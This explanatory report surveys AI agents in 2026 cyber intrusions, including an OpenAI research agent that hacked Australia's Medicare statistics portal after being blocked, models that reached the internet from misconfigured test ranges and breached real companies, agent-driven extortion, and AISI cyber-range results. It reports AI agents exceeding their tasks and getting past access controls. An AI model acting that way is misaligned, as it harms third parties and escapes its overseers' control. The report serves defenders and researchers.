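Suppose a flaw in the example company's website lets an attacker read every customer's orders. The company has lost a lot of data, but the attacker controls none of its machines and can't open the accounts staff's files. A worse flaw might let the attacker run commands on the web server, which would give them a foothold. Its usefulness would depend on which machines the server can reach and which credentials it stores. Hugging Face's dataset workers ran inside its production network and held credentials for it, so a flaw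 in one application allowed several clusters to be compromised. If the workers had run on an isolated server, the same flaw might have given the agents control of only that server.

Confirming an application breach is easier than ruling out a network compromise. The application's own logs may show misuse, but to rule out a wider compromise, investigators have to check other machines for connections from the breached one and find out whether anyone has used the credentials stored on the breached machine.

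### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up immunisation and other data.

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI gave an experimental model an ordinary research task, which was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. OpenAI never intended to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

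The Medicare agent's task was only to look something up, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face and myNetwork were working on hacking challenges, so someone had told them to break into something.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, which also blocked some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and found a way around these blocks.

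The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The example company's web server was open to the same kind of attack.

The agent used this access to run commands, read internal files and source code, and write files to the server. OpenAI says the agent was still trying to find the spending figure. It retrieved aggregate statistics, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records.

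*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information. But Australian officials described it as a collection of aggregate figures, separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026). The government also called it a standalone, outdated system. Albanese said the available evidence showed "no broader compromise to the Services Australia network", in a statement quoted in *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* (The Indian Express). The same article says people saw the incident as the first known case of an AI system hacking a government network. That overstates the incident, because the public evidence shows only that the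 agent breached one application and ran commands on its server.

When OpenAI first wrote to Services Australia, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, it said the model had retrieved some, but did not explain what they were for. Albanese had made his remark about the wider network several days before that statement. No source reports that the agent used these credentials anywhere, so there is no basis for calling the incident a network compromise. But investigators would have to know what the credentials gave access to before they could rule one out.

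OpenAI's review also found activity at other Australian agencies. Its agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics. A crime-mapping tool in New South Wales gives visitors' browsers credentials for requesting data, and when a model made requests through it, the system returned configuration details and logs. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI later added a fourth agency to the list, which also includes Services Australia. A model researching wildfires had used specially written queries at that fourth agency to infer details of a database that its owners had not meant to expose.

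Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially called the contacts with the other agencies "entirely normal". That description seems too mild, because agents used an exposed key and tried to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Those attempts failed, and OpenAI does not report that an agent took control of a server at any of these agencies.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

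OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 12 weeks after it happened. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI did not know about it either. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. The company then took four weeks to write to the agency. It attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

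The email arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, in a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed it until the security team made its daily check almost 36 hours later. The team began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

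The wording of OpenAI's email probably didn't help. It began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". Although it then explained that a model had used the flaw to read internal files, the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". A team that first hears that someone has already used a flaw in its website has a reason to look immediately for what they took, instead of just checking whether the flaw exists.

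The flaw was still there on 15 September, 88 days after the agent found it, and any other attacker could have used it in the meantime. Late notice also makes an investigation harder because organisations often delete old logs.

TechRadar considers the gap between discovery and disclosure the most significant delay. It was the shorter of the two, but OpenAI alone controlled it. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI published six other cases of unexpected behaviour by its models about a week before Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, but left this one out.

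OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models read stored copies of web pages. A model reading a stored copy can't send commands to the page's original server, so this restriction would have prevented the break-in unless the model bypassed it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff. If that is right, it would also have avoided most of the first eight weeks of delay.

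### The Spanish company

The Spanish case is much harder to judge because little about it is public. On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal-data breach in which the attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. Its deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, describes the attack in two sentences of *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. The agent searched for weaknesses in "generic files" and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws on its own until it found one that let it change personal data and view invoices.

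All of this comes from the affected company's notification, which Pérez Bes warned the AEPD still had to analyse, so the agency had not yet confirmed that the attack happened as described. ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack* notes that nobody had disclosed the victim, the attackers or the maker of the "well-known" language model behind the agent. It is also unclear how the company knew it was dealing with an agent. Anthropic could read the agent's instructions in the GTG-1002 case, but a victim normally can't. Very fast or oddly varied requests might suggest an agent but wouldn't prove it.

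News reports give conflicting accounts of the login. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* says the agent logged in through the company's publicly accessible files, which would suggest that one of them contained a password or something similar. ITPro reports that hackers logged in first and then deployed the agent inside. The AEPD attributes both the search and the login to the agent, but doesn't say that one led to the other.

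This affects what the case shows about agents, because if a person gave the agent a working password, the agent did not gain initial access by itself. The account may not have belonged to an employee, since many websites let customers open accounts.

Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026) reports that a person chose the target and started the agent. The AEPD is less specific, saying that a third party had apparently used the agent as an instrument. Either way, the attack was deliberate, unlike the Medicare break-in, where OpenAI wanted a statistic.

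According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the agent logged into the company's network, but the AEPD mentions only a system and an application. Nothing public indicates a network compromise. A flaw that lets one logged-in user see or alter other people's records would explain everything the company reported, without the attacker needing access to any other machine. If the company's account is right, this was an application breach that did real harm, since altered personal data can be harder to put right than copied data.

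The AEPD also hasn't said who noticed the breach or how long it lasted. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. A company can therefore meet the deadline even if the intrusion began months earlier.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and an open connection

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that its recently released model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's service during a cybersecurity test. The tester was Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that simulates attacks to measure what AI models can do. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given the model access to the internet (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). The model then exploited a vulnerability in the outside service.

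Irregular confirmed the error and said the incident "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, Muse Spark already had an internet connection, which nobody had meant to give it.

Irregular also said this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models breached three real organisations. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports that in one case, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude got into the real company's systems through weak passwords and extracted data, believing it was still in the exercise. OpenAI disclosed that, separately from the Hugging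 Face attack, its models had also used a misconfigured test environment to go online and hack an unnamed institution's website. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that this hack happened in the same Irregular evaluation.

Muse Spark may also have mistaken a real service for part of its exercise, but this is a guess, because Meta and Irregular did not say in their August statements what the model's task was or why it attacked that service.

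How far the model got is also uncertain. Meta referred only to a vulnerability in a third-party service. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the model altered the company's "internal environment". That report relied on unnamed people familiar with the incident. Financial Express goes further and says the model compromised the company's network. An "internal environment" could be a network, but it could equally be the files and settings of the one service the model attacked. The companies' statements establish an application breach, and The Information's report adds that the model may have changed something after gaining access, but neither is evidence that it moved to other machines.

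Irregular identified the breach and told Meta. The companies did not say when the break-in happened, or when anyone told the business whose service the model had attacked. Irregular said there were "no current open issues", which might mean that this business had fixed its flaw, or only that Irregular had fixed its test environment. When an outside company runs the test, a warning may have to pass from the tester to the AI developer and then to the victim, so there is one more step at which it could be delayed than there was for OpenAI's warning to Australia.

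## Two business networks reported breached within hours, autumn 2026

The Medicare agent ran commands on one server, and there is no evidence that it went further. In September and October 2026, two reports described agents that, under human direction, reached much more of a company within hours. In one case, an extortionist used agents to break into an unnamed company and take its most powerful credentials in under ten hours. In the other, agents working for a security start-up took less than twelve hours, not counting several days of earlier attempts, to find ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems.

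### An extortion attack in under ten hours

News stories about the first case trace back to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published on 2 September 2026. Unit 42 is the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls. Unit 42 responded to the break-in and heard from the attacker during negotiations. It has not named the victim or the AI models involved, or said when the attack happened.

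The attacker started on the internet, at a public interface that the company provided for other programs to send requests to. Unit 42 divides what followed into five stages:

| Stage | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| Entry and mapping | Broke in through the public interface and set an agent to map the internal services |
| Search for credentials | Had agents search the company's code for tokens and passwords that programmers had left in it |
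| Privilege escalation | Used the tokens to enter the company's store of secrets, and took master administrator credentials |
| Build system | Misused the system that automatically builds and tests the company's software, and took keys to its cloud accounts |
| AI services | Used the cloud keys to run the company's own AI models for later steps |

From the third stage on, the attacker used the company's own credentials, as an insider would. Unit 42 says the attack needed no new zero-day.

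The one control it credits with stopping the attacker is the code repository's strict rules about changes to its official version. During the fourth stage, these rules blocked the attacker's attempt to plant backdoors in the files that set up the company's cloud machines. In the UK test, a student and a maintainer had to spot the malicious code themselves.

The attacker took over the company's AI services, which made the company pay for part of the attack and hid the agents' traffic among normal use. The French-speaking activist had done much the same with stolen Claude keys.

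It is hard to tell which steps the agents did alone. Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous in the first sentence of its report, but writes in a diagram caption that the attacker set the objectives and made the "consequential decisions". Unit 42 credits agents with the mapping and the search for passwords. In its summary, it also credits them with seizing the administrator credentials, but in its stage-by-stage account it attributes that step to "the actor".

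It is least clear whether a person or an agent carried out the first step. Unit 42 describes the attacker using agents after gaining initial access, so a person may have found the weakness in the public interface. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*, a summary of a story in The Register, reports that the attacker told negotiators that agents executed every stage. An extortionist has a reason to exaggerate, and in Unit 42's own account the attacker said only that they had used leading AI models and agent software built for attacks.

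### Where agents save time

Unit 42 attributes the speed of the ten-hour attack mostly to shorter gaps between steps. An agent can read a tool's output and decide what to do next in seconds, faster than a person can. The attacker also ran several agents in parallel. Unit 42 doesn't say how long any stage took, so nobody outside can tell which went fastest.

Unit 42 later measured those gaps. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, a person exploited a vulnerable web application, planted a web shell (a small program that runs whatever commands the attacker sends it), and then handed over to an agent. The median gap between commands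 was 23.9 seconds with a person in control and 1.4 seconds with an agent.

That doesn't make the whole attack 17 times faster. One campaign lasted 12 days. In another, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every ten seconds. If its typical gap was close to 1.4 seconds, a smaller number of slow steps must have taken most of the time.

Agents also lose less time when something fails. One agent in these campaigns tried five methods of privilege escalation in a row. The Next Web (2026) describes an earlier extortion case, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which an agent went from a failed login to a working solution in 31 seconds. The agent deleted whole databases and wrote in its code that it had copied the data elsewhere first. Sysdig found no sign of a copy, so a victim who paid might have got nothing back.

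### What the two-week comparison rests on

Abdullahi (2026) writes in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* that the attack compressed weeks of work into a single day. The comparison is based on Unit 42's estimate that human operators would normally have needed around two weeks. Unit 42's investigators are experienced, but they don't explain how they reached this estimate, and no human team attacked the same network for comparison.

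It is unclear how many people are in the hypothetical team. Unit 42's report compares the attack to a coordinated effort by "multiple red teams", groups of testers who imitate attackers. News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026), which covers a later briefing by the company, compares it to the work of one penetration-testing team. How much faster the attack was also depends on how one counts the hours. Two weeks is 336 calendar hours, about 34 times as long as the attack, but testers who work eight hours a day for ten working days put in 80 hours, only eight times as long.

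Testers are also a poor guide to how fast criminals work, since they usually have to avoid disrupting the client's business. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that attackers needed 72 minutes to steal data in the 2025 incidents Unit 42 reviewed, down from 285 the year before. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter, mentions a record "breakout time" (how long an intruder takes to begin lateral movement) of 27 seconds, from an annual report by the security company CrowdStrike.

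Ten hours is slow compared with those figures, but the attacker in Unit 42's case did far more than copy some files, and even had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses. A team of testers is a fair comparison for that amount of work. But the comparison doesn't mean that companies used to have two weeks to respond before an intruder did any harm.

Unit 42 has a commercial interest in its estimate because it also sells the remedy. Its report ends with a link to its Frontier AI Defense service, and the briefing that News Anyway covered was about early findings from that service. At the briefing, the company also said that three weeks of internal tests had accomplished the equivalent of one to two years of penetration testing.

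Its vice-president for threat intelligence, Sherrod DeGrippo, said there that AI was giving low-skilled attackers "exponentially bigger and better capabilities". The ten-hour attack only weakly supports this, because Unit 42 attributes its speed to an attacker who understood how to use agents well. Unit 42 was more restrained in a February 2026 report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*, which said AI was "not an attacker's 'easy button'" but did remove a lot of friction.

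### Anthropic's business systems

The Washington Post first reported the second case on 26 October 2026. It had obtained a report by Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Everything public about the case comes from that report and from statements by Anthropic and people journalists consulted.

Cathedral's researchers chose the target and started the agents as part of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The programme authorised the work in principle, but the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral went "well beyond" them and hid some of its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as BuzzArena's *Anthropic a été piraté par des agents IA* reports. The flaws were also in other companies' software.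 Cathedral told those companies what it had found, but it is unclear whether they had agreed to any testing.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives the fullest account of the events. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to the products Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. Its agents took less than twelve hours to find routes to internal data, and Cathedral reported its findings in early October. Anthropic turned off the affected services until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities.

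Cathedral changed targets from Anthropic's software to the suppliers' when it switched from human researchers to agents, so the breaches don't show that agents are better than people at breaking in, despite how some coverage presents them. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that human researchers tried for a few days without success before Cathedral deployed the agents. The agents may have succeeded because they were faster or more thorough, or because the suppliers' software was easier to break into. To tell which, Cathedral would have had to set people to work on the suppliers' software or agents on Anthropic's.

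The routes gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The company says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work).

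TechRadar says the agents read the data, whereas BuzzArena says the researchers looked at it after the agents had found the way in.

It is also uncertain whether anyone entered Anthropic's own network, although TechRadar reports that someone did. Companies often use sales and personnel software that runs on the supplier's computers, and connect it to their messaging system with a stored token. An attacker who took over such a program could read Slack messages without passing through the customer's firewall. Neither company has publicly described the route, and the suppliers remain unnamed for security reasons. However, this case involves several connected systems, unlike the Medicare portal case, and agents appear to have found the first way in, which is uncertain in Unit 42's case.

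Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-based hacking and defence to the US government, so an alarming report helps it find customers. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the story appeared, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He said Cathedral had "found something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better, but added that connecting outside software is a problem for every company.

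### Time to intrude and time to respond

Suppose an intrusion takes ten hours and sets off a clear alert after one. Once somebody looks at the alert, they need another hour to confirm it and cut the attacker off.

One company's team reviews its alerts every morning at nine. An attacker who starts at six in the evening sets off an alert at seven and finishes at four in the morning, five hours before anyone looks. If the attack starts at six in the morning instead, the alert arrives at seven, and the team sees it at nine and ends the intrusion at ten, less than halfway through. If attacks begin at random times of day, the team stops only a third of them, because the alert has to arrive in the eight hours before a review. An attacker who knows the team's schedule can time the attack so that the alert arrives outside those hours.

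A second company pages a responder, who starts work within ten minutes at any time of day. Its team always cuts the attacker off after two hours and ten minutes. If the five stages of Unit 42's case had taken two hours each, the attacker would by then have mapped the network and just started looking for passwords.

Either team would do well against an intrusion that takes two weeks. If the alert came a tenth of the way through, on the second day, the team that checks once a day would end the intrusion on the third, more than eleven days before the attack was due to finish. Shortening the attack to ten hours therefore hurts that team's chances much more than the other's.

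Paging a person isn't always enough either. If an attacker steals data in 72 minutes and the alert comes after seven minutes, the second team cuts them off at 77 minutes, five minutes too late. Unit 42 recommends letting software act before a person does, by canceling credentials, ending login sessions, freezing the build system and isolating cloud accounts all at once. In the ten-hour case, the attacker had used agents to set up several independent ways back in, including login keys, cloud identities and changes to the build system, so a team that closed them one at a time would have given the attacker a chance to use the others.

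Palo Alto Networks profits from this advice, but the advice follows from the arithmetic. The drawback is false alarms, which could cost a company more than many intrusions if software froze its systems each time. A company would probably freeze systems only on the clearest signs of an intrusion and otherwise do something milder, such as making a user log in again.

Fast agents leave clear signs. Unit 42 suggests looking for bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins and rapid switches between refused and accepted attempts. In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, agents also wrote headings and explanatory notes into their commands, which human intruders rarely do. An attacker could tell the agents to slow down and leave out the headings and notes, but the slower pace would give defenders more time to respond.

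Anthropic's monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company says it shut off access "the same day". By then, Cathedral had already reached the salaries and transcripts.

### Official accounts of the autumn rise

According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

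Unit 42's case fits this description well. The attacker used known techniques, and the company could have made the attack much harder by keeping passwords out of its code. Anthropic's case fits less well. Security researchers quoted by TRT Haber called it a basic failure of security hygiene involving outside software, and breaking in through a supplier is an old method. But the suppliers had to fix their products afterwards, so at least some of the flaws were probably zero-days, which customers can't patch, though they can limit how much data each outside product can reach.

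Infobae reports that in July 2026 three researchers from the company Hacktron AI spent less than $3,000 on AI to get from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository. It took them under 72 hours, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. It isn't clear from the warning how many of the attacks succeeded, or whether agents found the way in. In all the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked over the summer, a person had found the way in.

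## Simulated company networks: The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Accounts of real intrusions often leave it unclear where an agent started and which steps a person took. In Unit 42's extortion case, either a person or an agent could have found the way in, and Cathedral changed both its attackers and its targets at once. Researchers can avoid these problems with a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attack or defence. They can set the agent's initial access, keep people out of the attack, and repeat the attack a dozen times.

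The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose test agent targeted the myNetwork project in July 2026, has reported results from three of its ranges. By November, two OpenAI models were taking over a fairly well-secured simulated company in every run they completed. But no agent had to break in from the internet in any of the three ranges. Two ranges deliberately start the agent inside the network, and a configuration error had much the same effect in the third. The results are therefore good evidence of what an agent can do inside a network, but very little evidence of whether it could have got in.

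### Why the starting position matters

To take over a company from outside, an agent has to get in and then succeed inside. Suppose an agent can take over 90% of the networks in which it has a foothold, but can get a foothold in only 10% of companies. Starting from the internet, it would take over about 9% of companies. A test that started inside the network would give a success rate of 90%, which is correct for an agent that already has a foothold but ten times a company's chance of being taken over from outside.

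Results from real campaigns include failed attempts to break in. GTG-1002 got into at most four of about thirty organisations, and the French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42. These attackers used older models than the best ones AISI has tested, and people directed much of the work, so the rates aren't directly comparable with success rates on a cyber range. But they do suggest how many attempts fail before reaching the point where a test inside the network starts.

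Companies that hire security testers often have them start inside the network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how these assumed-breach tests usually work. The client places the tester in its local network, which very often runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The tester then tries to become administrator of the domain, the group of machines and accounts that Active Directory manages together. The domain administrator has the most rights in the network. Starting inside keeps testers from spending their whole contract on the perimeter without reaching the internal defences that the client wanted to check.

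Happe and Cito add that assumed-breach tests vary from "loud", where the attackers don't mind being noticed, to "quiet", where they have to stay hidden. AISI's ranges are at the loud end, since nobody was watching for the agents.

### The Last Ones

AISI used to rely more on capture-the-flag puzzles, small hacking challenges similar to the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's move to its own ranges, Ghanem (2025) criticised such puzzles as unrealistic and too simple, and said they represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

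The puzzles were also becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each task would take a human expert at least eight hours.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and, at one point, work out how a program functions without its source code. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. The designers placed a sequence of weaknesses in the network, so there is always a route for the agent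 to find.

The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking programs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the sequence begins "at the point of initial network access", so the agent doesn't have to get past a perimeter. In most of the tests it could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, not login tokens like those that agents stole at Hugging Face.

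In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since three attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, just over halfway. In a real company, an intruder who got that far might already have done some harm.

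In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, so these results don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. The newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed, so it had probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much.

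That second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The May version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones has no security team and no defensive tools. It also doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would set off alerts, so the agent can make as many attempts as its budget allows. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access.

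Newer models soon came close to completing this range too, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. The best open-weight model that AISI had tested by July was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the intrusion it suffered. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. A full-length run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

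### What the designers changed in Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest description of the simulation.

The network has three Active Directory "forests", one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. A forest is a collection of one or more domains with its own accounts and administrators. An administrator of the corporate forest has no rights in the research forest unless the company has deliberately connected the two, so an attacker who takes over one forest still has to find a way into the next.

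The company's administrators also do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so an attacker who takes over an ordinary office computer shouldn't find an administrator's password there. Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, which makes it harder to tamper with. Staff use single sign-on, and the machines run endpoint protection.

The agent has to retrieve the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the built-in administrator account in the research domain. Some Windows login methods accept a proof made from the hash alone, so an intruder who has it can often act as the administrator without learning the password.

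The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the target. The agent gets only the goal, and the designers don't know of a solution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the security architecture, found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

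### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for a run of The Last Ones.

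GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long. Several headlines gave the time as five hours, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) presents this as the time the model took.

The agents had no planted route to follow, so they had to treat the network as a research problem. AISI says they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. When a tool they needed was broken or didn't exist, they repaired it or wrote one. They drew on cryptography and details of how Windows and its network protocols operate. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

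GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is informative because it had nearly completed The Last Ones. The gap between the generations was also small on simulated network attacks designed by Irregular, the company that ran the test in which Meta's model broke into an outside service. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 100% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%, whereas the gap on Zero Energy was total. A likely explanation is that the older model could follow a sequence of weaknesses that someone had arranged, but couldn't find a route through a network whose designers had tried to leave none. However, AISI changed several things between the two ranges, and the extra protections alone may have been enough to stop GPT-5.6 Sol.

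### The router error

AISI had meant the agent's machine in Zero Energy to be cut off from the internal network, so that the agent would first have to take over some of the company's externally reachable machines. A misconfigured router in the range let the agents skip this stage. They could forge connections that appeared to come from inside and reach the internal services directly.

The example company's firewall lets the accounts staff's computers connect to the database, and it identifies those computers by their addresses. A router at the edge of a network should reject anything that arrives from outside with an inside address. If it doesn't, an attacker may be able to impersonate a clerk's computer without the clerk's password or the VPN.

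In Zero Energy, the agents could use forged connections to reach the domain controllers, the servers that check logins and store the accounts for a domain. Domain controllers also store the hash the agents were looking for. The agents still had no account to log in with, but they could start studying and attacking these servers without breaking into anything else first.

Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". This was a hard version of an assumed-breach test, because the agents had an insider's network position but none of an insider's credentials, such as an accounts clerk's password. In the ten-hour extortion case, agents found passwords in the company's code, but AISI left none for these agents to find.

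The router error was one accidental gap in one range, so it doesn't show how often an agent could get past a boundary that worked as intended. AISI itself treats the error as part of the starting position. One could still argue that the agents breached a perimeter, since they had to notice that forged connections worked and then use them. Real companies misconfigure their routers too, and specialists who had spent five months on this network missed the error.

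The error also makes Zero Energy a weaker test of internal barriers than its design suggests. Companies divide their networks largely to keep an intruder on one machine away from the most important servers. The agents in Zero Energy could contact the domain controllers from the beginning, so the range mainly showed that those servers and services could not withstand an attacker who could already reach them.

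AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. If it reports the results separately, the difference will give an estimate of how much the perimeter helps.

### Other conditions that helped the agents

Several other features of the test made the network easier to attack than a well-run company would be:

- **Model safeguards.** AISI tested the models without the protections against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public versions.
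- **Security team.** Neither people nor AI systems were responding to alerts. The endpoint protection could act automatically, but nobody would come to isolate a machine or cancel a stolen credential.
- **Windows protections.** AISI turned off a group of features that includes Credential Guard, because they worked badly on simulated machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in a protected part of a computer's memory, so an intruder can't easily copy them and use them elsewhere.
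- **Updates.** The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that installed updates promptly would have closed any flaws fixed since then.
- **Cloud services.** The whole network ran on the company's own simulated machines. AISI notes that this is unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security.
- **The goal.** The agents had to obtain one password hash. A thief would also have to find the valuable research and get it out of the network.

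The missing security team is probably the most important of these for judging the danger to a well-defended company. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack lasted 15 hours, so a team that cuts off intruders within about two hours of an alert would have had plenty of time to stop it, if an alert arrived and somebody took it seriously. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used other simulated networks and found that adding AI defenders reduced attacking agents' success from 41–100% to 0–55%.

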